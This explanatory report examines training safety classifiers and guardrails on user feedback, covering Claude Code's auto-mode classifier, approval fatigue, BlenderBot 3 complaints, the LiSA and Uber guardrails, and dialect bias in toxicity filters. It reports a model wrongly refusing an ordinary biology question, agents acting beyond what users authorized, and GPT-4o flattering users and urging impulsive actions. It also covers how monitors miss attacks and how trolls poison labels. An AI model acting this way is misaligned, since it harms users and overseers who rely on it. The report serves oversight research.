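Yue and Vance studied how well models measure toxicity but didn't train a classifier on the models' labels. A classifier trained on Haiku's labels for news comments would probably learn to treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. The problem may not carry over to chatbots, because in a set of conversations between people and chatbots, Haiku flagged harmless turns about equally often with and without "you". Other patterns may matter more in those conversations, and the model's overall agreement with human labels wouldn't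 reveal them. An operator can look for them by having people label a random sample and comparing the model's error rates across topics, kinds of wording and groups of users.

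## Approval clicks in Claude Code as training labels

In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stops before it runs a command or edits a file, and the user clicks to approve or reject the action. Because these decisions are about actions rather than written replies, a wrong approval can delete a database. Users make the decisions as part of their ordinary work, so the labels cost nothing to collect, whereas OpenAI had to hire contractors and check their work. A developer might therefore be tempted to train a blocking classifier on them.

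In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or rejects actions in the user's place. Anthropic says the classifier follows written instructions and doesn't mention training it on users' clicks. Anthropic's *Data usage* says the company may train new Claude models on coding sessions from consumer accounts whose owners allow it, but that doesn't mean their clicks are used as labels for the classifier.

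### A classifier built from written rules

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes the classifier as a general-purpose language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a long prompt. The prompt contains instructions for working out what a command would really do and whether the user has authorized it. It also has more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, and a short list of exceptions. Users can change the rules and name the servers they trust.

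Many actions never reach the classifier. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, partly because version control lets the user review the edits later. For most other actions, the classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is to block, it reasons about the action before deciding again. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous.

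| Test set | Number of actions | What counts as an error | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocking a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Missing a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missing a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

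The second stage prevents most wrongful blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate reflects only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite shared history.

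Employees' clicks did help Anthropic find test cases. Each of the 52 actions had been either denied by an employee or flagged afterwards. The test therefore leaves out any dangerous action that an employee approved and that was never flagged.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. After seeing some of these attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the user's environment. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of the ones the old version had caught.

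### How often people notice a dangerous command

People who have to approve one command after another tend to stop reading them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. In March 2026 the company reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but many developers admit they don't look closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't, and a difference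 remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each group used agents.

Anthropic also measured how often people catch a dangerous command. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

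| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

An operator who treated the testers' clicks as correct would count those 800 blocks as false positives. By that standard the classifier would be wrong about 806 of the 1,053 commands, even though every one of them was dangerous.

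The testers also did worse later in sessions, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't give the size of each group. If these were the only two groups, an overall rate of 13.6% would mean that roughly 300 testers saw the command late and about 15 of them blocked it. The difference would then be too large to attribute to chance. But Anthropic doesn't say whether testers saw the command at a random point. If they didn't, the late group may include more people who click quickly and so get through more prompts.

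The study has other limits. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Developers might be more careful with their own projects. Since every swapped command was dangerous, the study can't show how often people or the classifier block harmless ones. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and 937 blocks would be weaker evidence if the same few commands recurred. The company also had an interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default. Anthropic had said in its March post that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

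People would probably do even worse with dangerous commands that look routine. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, points out that the classifier's default rules let the agent install the packages a project lists, although an attacker may have tampered with one of them. A user who approves such a command has little chance of noticing the danger from the approval prompt.

### What a classifier would learn from the clicks

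In a hypothetical log of 100,000 permission prompts, 1,000 are for dangerous commands. Users reject 3% of all prompts, the rate Anthropic found in real use, and 13.6% of the dangerous ones, the rate in the study. The result is only a rough guide because the number of dangerous commands is invented and the two rejection rates come from different groups of people.

| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
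|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 136 | 864 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 2,864 | 96,136 | 99,000 |
| Total | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |

The log labels 864 dangerous commands "accept". Of its 3,000 "reject" labels, only 136 mark a dangerous command, which is under 5%.

A classifier trained on this log would learn to predict how often users reject each kind of command. With a threshold of 0.5, it would probably block almost nothing, because users approve even dangerous commands 86% of the time. It would still agree with 97% of the clicks, so the operator might think it was working well.

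The log contains some useful information, since users reject dangerous commands nearly five times as often as harmless ones. If they rejected every kind of harmless command 2.9% of the time, a threshold of 10% would separate the two groups perfectly. But users reject some harmless commands much more often than others. Suppose 5,000 of the harmless commands would save the agent's work to the project's history, and users reject 30% of these because they prefer to do it themselves. The classifier would then score these commands higher than the dangerous ones. Any threshold low enough to catch the dangerous commands would also block all 5,000, and only one in six blocked commands would be dangerous.

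Fatigue also adds a systematic error. If session length is one of the classifier's inputs, it may learn that users reject dangerous commands 17% of the time early on but only 5% later. If it blocks commands whose predicted chance of rejection is above 10%, it would block a dangerous command in the first few minutes and allow the same command three hours later. Users most need the classifier late in a long session, because by then they have stopped reviewing commands carefully.

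Standing permissions could distort the log further. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking for approval. If an operator counted every command run under such a rule as accepted, one decision could produce thousands of labels that don't reflect any review of the individual commands.

### What a rejection can mean

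Users may reject a command for reasons unrelated to danger, but the log records every rejection the same way. A developer might stop the agent from running a project's tests because they would delete real data, because the request was only to explain the code, or because the tests take ten minutes and a meeting is about to start. A classifier should learn to block the command in the first case. In the second, whether to block it depends on the request, and the third provides no information about whether to block it.

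Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working, allowing more than one answer. Of those who responded, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they asked for. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Stepping in includes more than clicking "reject", but the answers suggest that most objections are about getting the right work done.

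*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from almost 18,000 real sessions with coding agents. In Claude Code, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent's work, rejecting it or reporting that something was broken. The rate reached 74% for user interface work, where people often have strong views about how things should look. A classifier that treated pushback as a sign of danger would be especially likely to flag interface changes.

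Rejecting a suggestion about code doesn't always mean the suggestion was wrong. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) examines how developers respond when agents comment on their code. The most common reason for not adopting a comment was that the developer had designed the code that way on purpose. The comment being incorrect was a less common reason.

Logs often omit the reason for a decision. Anthropic's documentation for Cowork, a sister product to Claude Code, lists the fields recorded for a permission decision, including the tool's name, "accept" or "reject", and where the decision came from. The record distinguishes rejecting an action from aborting it, which might help identify some cases of "not now", but none of the listed fields gives a reason.

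Users sometimes reject an action because it breaks a rule they never wrote down. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code and two other agents on tasks such as deleting old files. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete the files from certain experiments but doesn't mention that colleagues' files are off limits. A user would be right to reject the deletion of a colleague's file, but the log would pair that rejection with a request that seems to allow it. Across the three products, 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the information the agent had gathered.

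On these tasks, Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorized ones. Its decisions varied, and in a repeat of the test it approved 16 of the 24. When the researchers added the missing rule to each request, the share of out-of-scope actions it approved fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of authorized ones it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. The added rules came from the benchmark's answer key, so rules written by real users would probably help less. Still, the classifier improved because it had better information about what the user wanted, which thousands more unexplained clicks would not have supplied.

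### Getting better labels from the same users

People pay more attention to some decisions than to others. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern in interruptions. The call that hands over the agent's plan made up 0.1% of all its tool calls but was the last call in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. An operator therefore learns more from the approval of a plan, because the user was quite likely to reject it. But a user may reject a plan because it is too complicated or solves the wrong problem, so these labels are better suited to training an agent to do what users want than to training a classifier to detect danger.

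More important decisions aren't always independent of the agent either. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts worked on a statistical analysis with Claude Code. In 86% of cases, they chose the option the agent had been assigned to favour. A model trained on such choices would partly learn from the agent's own recommendations.

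Asking developers for a reason would help separate danger from inconvenience, and they often explain themselves anyway when they correct an agent. People can sort these explanations. Two annotators for Baumann and colleagues, working independently, agreed on the type of pushback, or that there was none, in 80 of 90 cases. The inexpensive model that then labelled the whole collection was right in only 67 of 100 cases, so an operator would need to check its work before using it to produce training labels.

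An operator could also use rejections to decide what to review, much as Anthropic did when it looked for test cases among employees' denials. In the log of 100,000 prompts, a reviewer would find one dangerous command in every 22 rejections, compared with one in every 100 prompts chosen at random. But 864 of the 1,000 dangerous commands are among the approvals, and finding ten of them would take about 1,100 random checks of approvals. The operator could occasionally insert a harmless test prompt that looks dangerous, as in the study, to see how closely users are reading and how far to trust their approvals.

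Auto mode changes which approval clicks are available as training labels. It is now the default mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach, and the user may never judge whether the block was right. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The remaining clicks therefore come largely from people who have chosen manual mode and from sessions where the classifier repeatedly blocks actions. A new classifier trained on them would learn little about the ordinary sessions where it would mostly be used.

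## Chatbots and guardrails that learn from users' complaints

Complaining about a chatbot's response is optional, unlike answering a permission prompt in Claude Code, and most people don't bother. A complaint is therefore a more deliberate judgement than an approval click, but the people who complain aren't a random sample of users, and a few of them are trying to mislead the system.

### The thumbs-down button on BlenderBot 3

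In August 2022, Meta put an experimental chatbot on a public website for adults in the United States, partly to collect feedback for training later versions. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how users could rate each message with a thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs-down, a menu let them say whether the message was off topic, nonsensical, rude, spam or bad for some other reason. The chatbot then apologized and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

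A separate classifier already replaced messages it labeled unsafe with a change of subject, so users could report only the rude messages it had missed. If a harmless conversation set off the classifier, the user saw an abrupt change of subject, and the closest complaint on the menu was "Off Topic / Ignoring Me". A complaint about a wrongful block would probably have looked like one about a chatbot that couldn't follow the conversation.

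Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 2.76 million of the chatbot's messages from the first three and a half months. About 31% of users gave feedback at least once, but more than 95% of messages got none. The researchers then had paid online crowdworkers rate samples of the messages. Three people rated each message, and the majority decided.

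| Users' reaction | Number of messages | Share that crowdworkers rated good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Thumbs down: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Thumbs down: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs down: other | 5,195 | 70.5% |

Messages with a thumbs-up were only slightly better than messages with no reaction. A thumbs-down is more informative, but about half of the complaints were about messages that crowdworkers considered good.

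Users also left most bad messages unreported. If the crowdworkers' rates hold for all the messages, about 495,000 were bad, and users complained about 29,000 of those, or 6%. Users reported an even smaller share of the inappropriate messages. Crowdworkers judged 1.1% of the chatbot's messages inappropriate, which would be about 30,000. Users flagged 2,272, but nearly half of those flags were on good messages, so the flags caught at most about 4% of the inappropriate ones. An operator who took silence as approval would label nearly all the rest "accept".

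The crowdworkers' ratings are also an imperfect standard, because the result depends on how researchers combine them. In an earlier, smaller check, Shuster and colleagues counted a message as disliked if at least one of three crowdworkers objected to it. Under that rule, crowdworkers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes, which makes complaints look like the more reliable signal. With a majority vote, as in the table, crowdworkers agreed with about 90% of likes and only half of dislikes.

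Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the feedback and the crowdworkers' ratings, then used its scores to train the chatbot to write more good messages and fewer bad ones. The share of good responses rose from 85.3% to 94.4%. Since the crowdworkers' ratings were part of the training data, the result doesn't show how much the chatbot would have improved from users' complaints alone.

### Telling trolls from helpful users

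Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways for a chatbot to learn from the public without learning from people who enjoy teaching it to misbehave. The researchers divided 200 messages that crowdworkers had labelled safe or unsafe among simulated users, with about ten messages each. Half of the users were helpers, who gave the correct labels. The other half were trolls, who reversed 80% of theirs, so about 40% of all labels were wrong. A classifier trained on this mixture had an error rate of 31%, compared with 4% when everyone was a helper.

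To find the bad labels, Ju and colleagues split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and compared its predictions with the users' labels on the part left out. They repeated this for each part. Deleting every label that disagreed with the prediction reduced the error rate to 19%. Deleting all the labels of any user who disagreed with the predictions too often reduced it only to 23%, because this also removed the messages that trolls had labeled correctly. Doing both reduced it to 12%. Someone who knew exactly which labels were the trolls' could have reached 8%.

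Looking at all of a user's labels helps because trolls tend to give bad labels repeatedly. If the model's predictions are right 80% of the time, they will differ from 20% of a helper's labels and 68% of a troll's. A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence, but over ten labels, about 94% of trolls and only 3% of helpers will have at least five mismatches. However, an honest user who mostly asks about a subject the model gets wrong will also look like a troll, and the operator would then delete the labels it most needed.

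None of the methods helped against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who submit only subtly unsafe messages and mark all of them safe. The error rate was 21% with no filtering and 28% with the method that had worked best elsewhere. Nobody in the training data labels that kind of message correctly, so the model can't learn the right answer. A user can produce the same data without being malicious, because someone who asks for something harmful, gets it and presses thumbs up has also marked an unsafe message as safe.

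Removing trolls would have made the complaints about BlenderBot 3 only slightly more reliable. Xu and colleagues classed a conversation as hostile if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages. In hostile conversations, 50% of the "inappropriate" flags were on messages that crowdworkers rated good, compared with 44% in ordinary conversations. Discarding every flag from a hostile conversation would therefore have lowered the overall share of these questionable flags only from 45.8% to 44%. Most of them came from people who otherwise behaved normally but were careless, pressed the wrong option or had a different idea of what is rude.

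Ju and colleagues also tried their approach on 527 messages that real people wrote to BlenderBot 3. Pooling each person's messages again worked better than judging every message separately, but this test involved finding bad messages, not bad feedback. The researchers left open whether a chatbot's errors would grow or shrink over many rounds of such learning.

### Who complains and who doesn't

A user whose harmless question is refused, such as someone whose ordinary biology question Claude Fable 5 blocked, knows something went wrong, but a user who wanted a harmful answer and got one has no reason to object. In the earlier example of a million responses, suppose that 5% of people who get a refusal complain, whatever they asked for, and that 2% of people who get a harmful answer complain.

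| What happened | Number of responses | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier blocked a harmless response | 4,995 | 250 |
| The classifier blocked a harmful response | 900 | 45 |
| The classifier let a harmful response through | 100 | 2 |

The operator gets 295 complaints that the classifier is too strict and two that it is too lenient. Most of the 295 are justified, so they are useful evidence about wrongful blocks. But the complaints provide almost no evidence about harmful responses the classifier failed to block, which may be far more serious. If the operator raises the threshold until the complaints die down, more harmful responses will get through. Most will go to people who asked for them and are unlikely to complain, so complaints will keep falling even as the classifier misses more harmful responses.

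The complaint rates in this example are invented, but studies of real conversations fit the pattern. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that, in two public collections of chats, the prompts behind well-received answers were slightly more toxic than other prompts. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used language models to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the chatbot might have distorted a user's beliefs or decisions. Most users who had acted on a conspiracy theory that the chatbot had confirmed went on believing it. Users who had sent a partner or relative a message written by the chatbot often regretted it at once, frequently after the message had damaged the relationship. People seem more likely to object when the harm is quick and obvious to them. The study could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation to express it, so it probably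 missed some.

Complaints are also too rare to cover every topic. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that programmers using an assistant called Cider Chat clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 0.6% of turns. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) adds that these ratings are too crude to show an operator whether the problem was safety, bias or something else. BlenderBot 3's menu partly solved that problem, but it had no option for reporting that the chatbot had been too cautious.

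### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, encourage their doubts and anger, and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the model's training. The episode is evidence that training on users' reactions can cause drift that tests before release don't catch. It isn't evidence about how well a blocking classifier can learn from complaints, because the reward steered the model that writes the responses and didn't block anything.

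Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update because users had responded well. It finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

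The trial with users was a weak check because it relied partly on the same signal as the training. OpenAI judges such trials by measures that include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well. An operator who trains a blocking classifier on complaints and then counts complaints to check whether it has improved would have the same problem.

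The thumbs data may not have been the main cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and believes the changes together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper about chatbots that play characters, describes the causes of similar trouble in more detail. It reports that users tend to press thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when both sides exchange thanks and good wishes, so a model trained on those clicks learns to value pleasantries. The balance of likes and dislikes also differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and making images, so a model could predict the clicks by recognizing the kind of conversation, without judging the response. A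 blocking classifier trained on thumbs-down clicks could do the same and block whole topics where dislikes are common. The researchers stopped training their chatbot directly on these signals and now use them only as one of several scores for choosing between candidate responses.

### How LiSA turns reports into rules

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Google, proposes a way for a guardrail to learn from users' complaints without being retrained. The guardrail is a small general-purpose language model that decides whether to allow an AI agent's action, such as passing on a piece of personal information. When users report mistakes, the system turns their reports into written rules and adds the relevant ones to the guardrail's prompt. If no rule fits a case, the guardrail decides as it would have before any reports.

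At the end of each day, a larger model reads the new reports and writes up to three broad rules. One rule from the experiments is that people in confidential jobs may share general or public information. Each rule is a recommendation to either allow or refuse, and the system merges rules that mean nearly the same thing.

A broad rule can give the wrong answer in borderline cases. In the experiments, for example, some reports were about telling other people that a man named Ben had attended a public lecture. Sharing this was usually acceptable if the lecture was ordinary, but not if it involved a fringe group with radical beliefs. The system therefore looks for similar reports with conflicting labels and writes a pair of local rules, one for allowing and one for refusing. These rules list the details that separate the two kinds of case. The guardrail receives up to two relevant local rules,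 along with the number of reports for and against each.

Broad rules have to pass a test before the guardrail sees them. Let $s$ be the number of reports that support a rule and $c$ the number that contradict it. Let $\theta$ be the rule's reliability, meaning the chance that it is right about a new case. If every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 was equally likely before the reports came in, then afterwards

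$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(1+s,\; 1+c)$$

This distribution is wide when there are few reports and narrows as more arrive. LiSA takes the distribution's 5% quantile, the value that $\theta$ exceeds with 95% probability, and uses the rule only if this lower bound is at least 0.55. When no report contradicts the rule, the bound is $0.05^{1/(s+1)}$.

| Supporting reports | Contradicting reports | Share supporting | Lower bound | Does LiSA use the rule? |
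|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.22 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.61 | Yes |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 | Yes |
| 6 | 1 | 86% | 0.53 | No |
| 7 | 1 | 88% | 0.57 | Yes |

No reports contradict the first four rules, but the bound distinguishes a rule with one supporting report from a rule with ten. One contradicting report raises the number of supporting reports needed from five to seven.

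The bound depends on the counts, and the way Kim and colleagues set the initial counts is questionable. They treat a day's reports as one batch. Every report in the batch with the label a new rule recommends counts for that rule, whatever the report is about, and the rest count against it. Suppose users file nine reports in a day, eight about something the guardrail wrongly refused and one about a leak of medical records it allowed. Any new rule for allowing something starts with eight reports for it and one against, which gives a bound of 0.61, so the rule takes effect immediately even if only one of the eight was about its subject. A rule against leaking medical records starts with one report for it and eight against, which gives a bound of about 0.04, so LiSA doesn't use the rule.

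This matters because wrongly blocked users are the most likely to complain. If most reports came from them, rules that loosen the guardrail would pass easily and rules that tighten it would seldom pass. A local rule might still cover the leak, but only if someone had also reported a similar case with the opposite label. An operator could fix the problem by counting only reports about the same subject as the rule.

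### How well LiSA worked with simulated reports

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three sets of cases. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ test judgments about whether sharing certain information is appropriate, and AgentHarm contains harmful tasks for AI agents. The guardrail judged 50 or 60 cases a day for five or ten days. Each evening, the system received a report on every case the guardrail had got wrong, and the researchers then tested it on separate cases it never learned from. To simulate unreliable users, they flipped some of the reported labels at random.

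The scores below are macro-F1 scores from the last day, averaged over the three test sets. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for allowed and refused cases.

| What the system keeps from the reports | No labels flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| A checklist | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules with no lower bound | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
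| LiSA's broad and local rules | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

LiSA also did best on each test set separately, with either of the two small models used as the guardrail. Broad rules without a lower bound were nearly as good when the reports were accurate, but lost most of their advantage when 20% were wrong. One bad report can become a rule that affects many later decisions, whereas one stored as a single case affects only similar cases.

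LiSA's local rules help when reports are accurate, and its lower bound helps when some are wrong. With accurate reports, removing the local rules lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.931, while removing the bound barely changed it. With 20% of labels flipped, removing the bound lowered the score from 0.917 to 0.854. Replacing the bound with the plain share of supporting reports lowered it to 0.883, because a rule with a single report then looks perfect.

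The simulated reports were much better than real ones would be. Every mistake produced a report, whereas BlenderBot 3's users complained about only 6% of bad messages. The simulation also left out complaints about correct decisions, such as those from users who resent being refused something harmful.

Flipping labels in the simulation did not produce any trolls who object to correct refusals. The guardrail has only two options, so when it is wrong, flipping the correct label gives the guardrail's own decision. A flipped report therefore represents a user endorsing a mistake. The score of 0.917 doesn't measure how well LiSA would handle trolls who object to correct refusals.

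The flips were also independent. If ten people share the same wrong belief about a topic, their reports agree and the bound rises to 0.76, just as it would if they were right. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be delayed, correlated or systematically wrong.

An operator worried about complaints from people who were rightly blocked could require more evidence for rules that loosen the guardrail. LiSA allows separate thresholds for rules that loosen it and rules that tighten it. With a threshold of 0.75, a rule for allowing something would need ten supporting reports and none against. The researchers don't claim to have shown that this controls the balance between wrongful blocks and misses, because most surviving rules in their short simulations soon had very high bounds.

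Keeping the guardrail fixed instead of retraining it lets an operator read the rules and see why its decisions have changed, which is hard to do with a retrained model's parameters. But LiSA rebuilds its rules from stored material every day, so to get rid of a bad rule, the operator has to delete both the rule and the material it came from. The procedure also has no step where a person approves a rule before it takes effect.

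### Investigating before changing the policy

Uber's guardrail for its customer-facing AI agents also relies on written rules, but users can't change them directly. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that checks requests and responses against lists of what each agent may and may not do. A ride-booking assistant, for instance, shouldn't give medical advice. New attacks, changes in traffic and confirmed errors can prompt Uber to revise the lists, but such signals "initiate investigation; they never modify an active policy automatically". The paper doesn't mention complaints as a separate signal, but under this rule a complaint could at most lead to an investigation.

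The investigation begins with a sample of real interactions, which a stronger model judges without seeing the guardrail's decisions. Independent reviewers then settle the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree, and check a sample of those where they agree. This can uncover harmful responses that users were happy with, which no system based on complaints would find. The method resembles an audit sample, except that a model makes the first judgement and reviewers see only some of the agreements. If the model and the guardrail make the same mistake, reviewers will find it only if that case is among the agreements they check.

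Another program groups the confirmed errors and suggests changes to a draft of the lists. It can't change labels or the active policy, or approve its own suggestions. Uber tests the draft on examples that didn't prompt the changes, including clear-cut cases, attacks and live traffic, and a person has to approve it. The new version first runs alongside the old one without affecting decisions, then makes real decisions for a limited share of traffic, and finally takes over fully. If something goes wrong, Uber restores the previous version.

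Uber also limits how many examples can come from one source, so that no one person can dominate the sample. If 100 people each send one report and a troll sends 200, two thirds of the reports are the troll's. With a limit of five per person, the troll's share falls below 5%. A per-person limit would also strengthen LiSA, where ten reports raise a rule's bound to 0.76 even if they all come from one person. If each person could count only once, the bound would stay at 0.22. Someone with many accounts could get round such a limit. Uber partly guards against that by keeping near-duplicates and variants of the same attack together, so that an attacker can't influence both the proposed change and the test of it.

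Pal and colleagues measured the effect of revising the lists, but they used a mostly synthetic benchmark rather than errors that users had reported. They divided the benchmark into three parts and tested each version of the lists on a part that hadn't influenced it. The share of unacceptable messages that got through fell from 11.5% to 5.1% after the first revision and to 2.7% after the second. Wrongful blocks fell from 4.8% to 2.7%, then rose to 3.9%. Because each version was tested on different examples, small changes may be due to chance. Uber reports that in live use the guardrail wrongly blocks messages less than 1% of the time and wrongly allows them less than 2% of the time.

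Reviewing every change takes longer than LiSA's daily updates, and meanwhile users keep running into the same wrongful block. A company with many agents also needs enough reviewers to keep up. LiSA's automatic rules make more sense where a wrong decision does little harm and is easy to reverse, such as when deciding whether an office assistant may share a meeting agenda. Where a mistake could be serious, an operator could still use LiSA to draft rules from complaints, then test and approve them as Uber does.

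## Dialect in toxicity filters and reverted edits on Wikipedia

Some classifiers wrongly block one group's harmless writing far more often than another's. People often conflate two explanations for this, that the classifier inherits a bias from its labels and that a feedback loop then makes the bias worse. The evidence is strong for the first but much weaker for the second, where the best study of a real system found mixed results.

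### Inherited bias and amplified bias

A common standard of fairness, called equality of opportunity, requires a classifier to block harmless text from two groups, A and B, at the same rate:

$$P(\text{blocked} \mid \text{harmless}, A) = P(\text{blocked} \mid \text{harmless}, B)$$

Suppose the first version of a classifier wrongly blocks 46% of harmless posts in one dialect and 9% in another, a gap of 37 percentage points. If every later version trains on fresh labels from the same prejudiced reviewers, the gap may stay at 37 points for years. In that case, the classifier has inherited the reviewers' bias but not amplified it. Amplification means the gap grows from one version to the next because each trains on data that the previous one filtered or labelled.

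Testing a single version of the classifier can't distinguish inherited bias from amplification, however bad the result. The difference matters because better labels can correct an inherited bias, but stopping amplification also requires labels for the posts that the classifier blocks.

### African American English in hate-speech data

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for offensive language. They used each tweet's words to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them, or in what they call White-aligned English. In both collections, the more strongly a tweet's words suggested African American English, the more likely crowdworkers were to have labelled it offensive or abusive.

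The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and counted its mistakes by dialect.

| Training data | Mistake | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Called offensive when the label was something else | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 25,000 tweets | Called harmless when the label was something else | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| 100,000 tweets | Called abusive when the label was something else | 26.0% | 4.5% |
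| 100,000 tweets | Called harmless when the label was something else | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers were too strict with tweets in African American English and too lenient with the others, but overall accuracy didn't show this. The first classifier was right about 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and 87.5% of the others, so it appeared to work better for the group it treated worse. This was possible because crowdworkers had labelled almost all of the test tweets in African American English as offensive. The classifier was wrong about 46.3% of those not labelled offensive but only 5.7% of all the tweets in the dialect, so at most about 12% can have been labelled not offensive.

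These error rates treat the crowdworkers' labels as correct, but the researchers suspected those labels of bias. Sap and colleagues therefore also ran the classifiers on unlabeled tweets. The first classifier gave tweets in African American English an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for White-aligned tweets. For tweets by people who had reported their race, the averages were 20.0% for African Americans and 13.5% for white people. This comparison doesn't depend on the crowdworkers' labels for the tweets being compared, but it assumes that neither group's tweets are more offensive on average.

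The pattern extends beyond these collections. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found racial bias in all of them.

### Telling labellers about the dialect

Sap and colleagues also tested whether labellers would judge the same tweets differently with more context. They divided crowdworkers into three groups and collected five judgements from each group on each of 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and the third received a prompt to consider the author's likely race.

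| Share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English | Text only | Dialect shown | Prompted to consider race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does this offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first column are statistically significant except the drop from 26.9% to 23.2%. Since the text stayed the same, at least part of the association between dialect and offensiveness came from how people labelled the tweets.

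The experiment doesn't show which labels were right. Three quarters of the crowdworkers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. A chatbot company that copied the method would also have to guess its users' dialect or race, which many users would object to.

The choice of labellers also affects the ratings. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study, also led by Sap, in which labellers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

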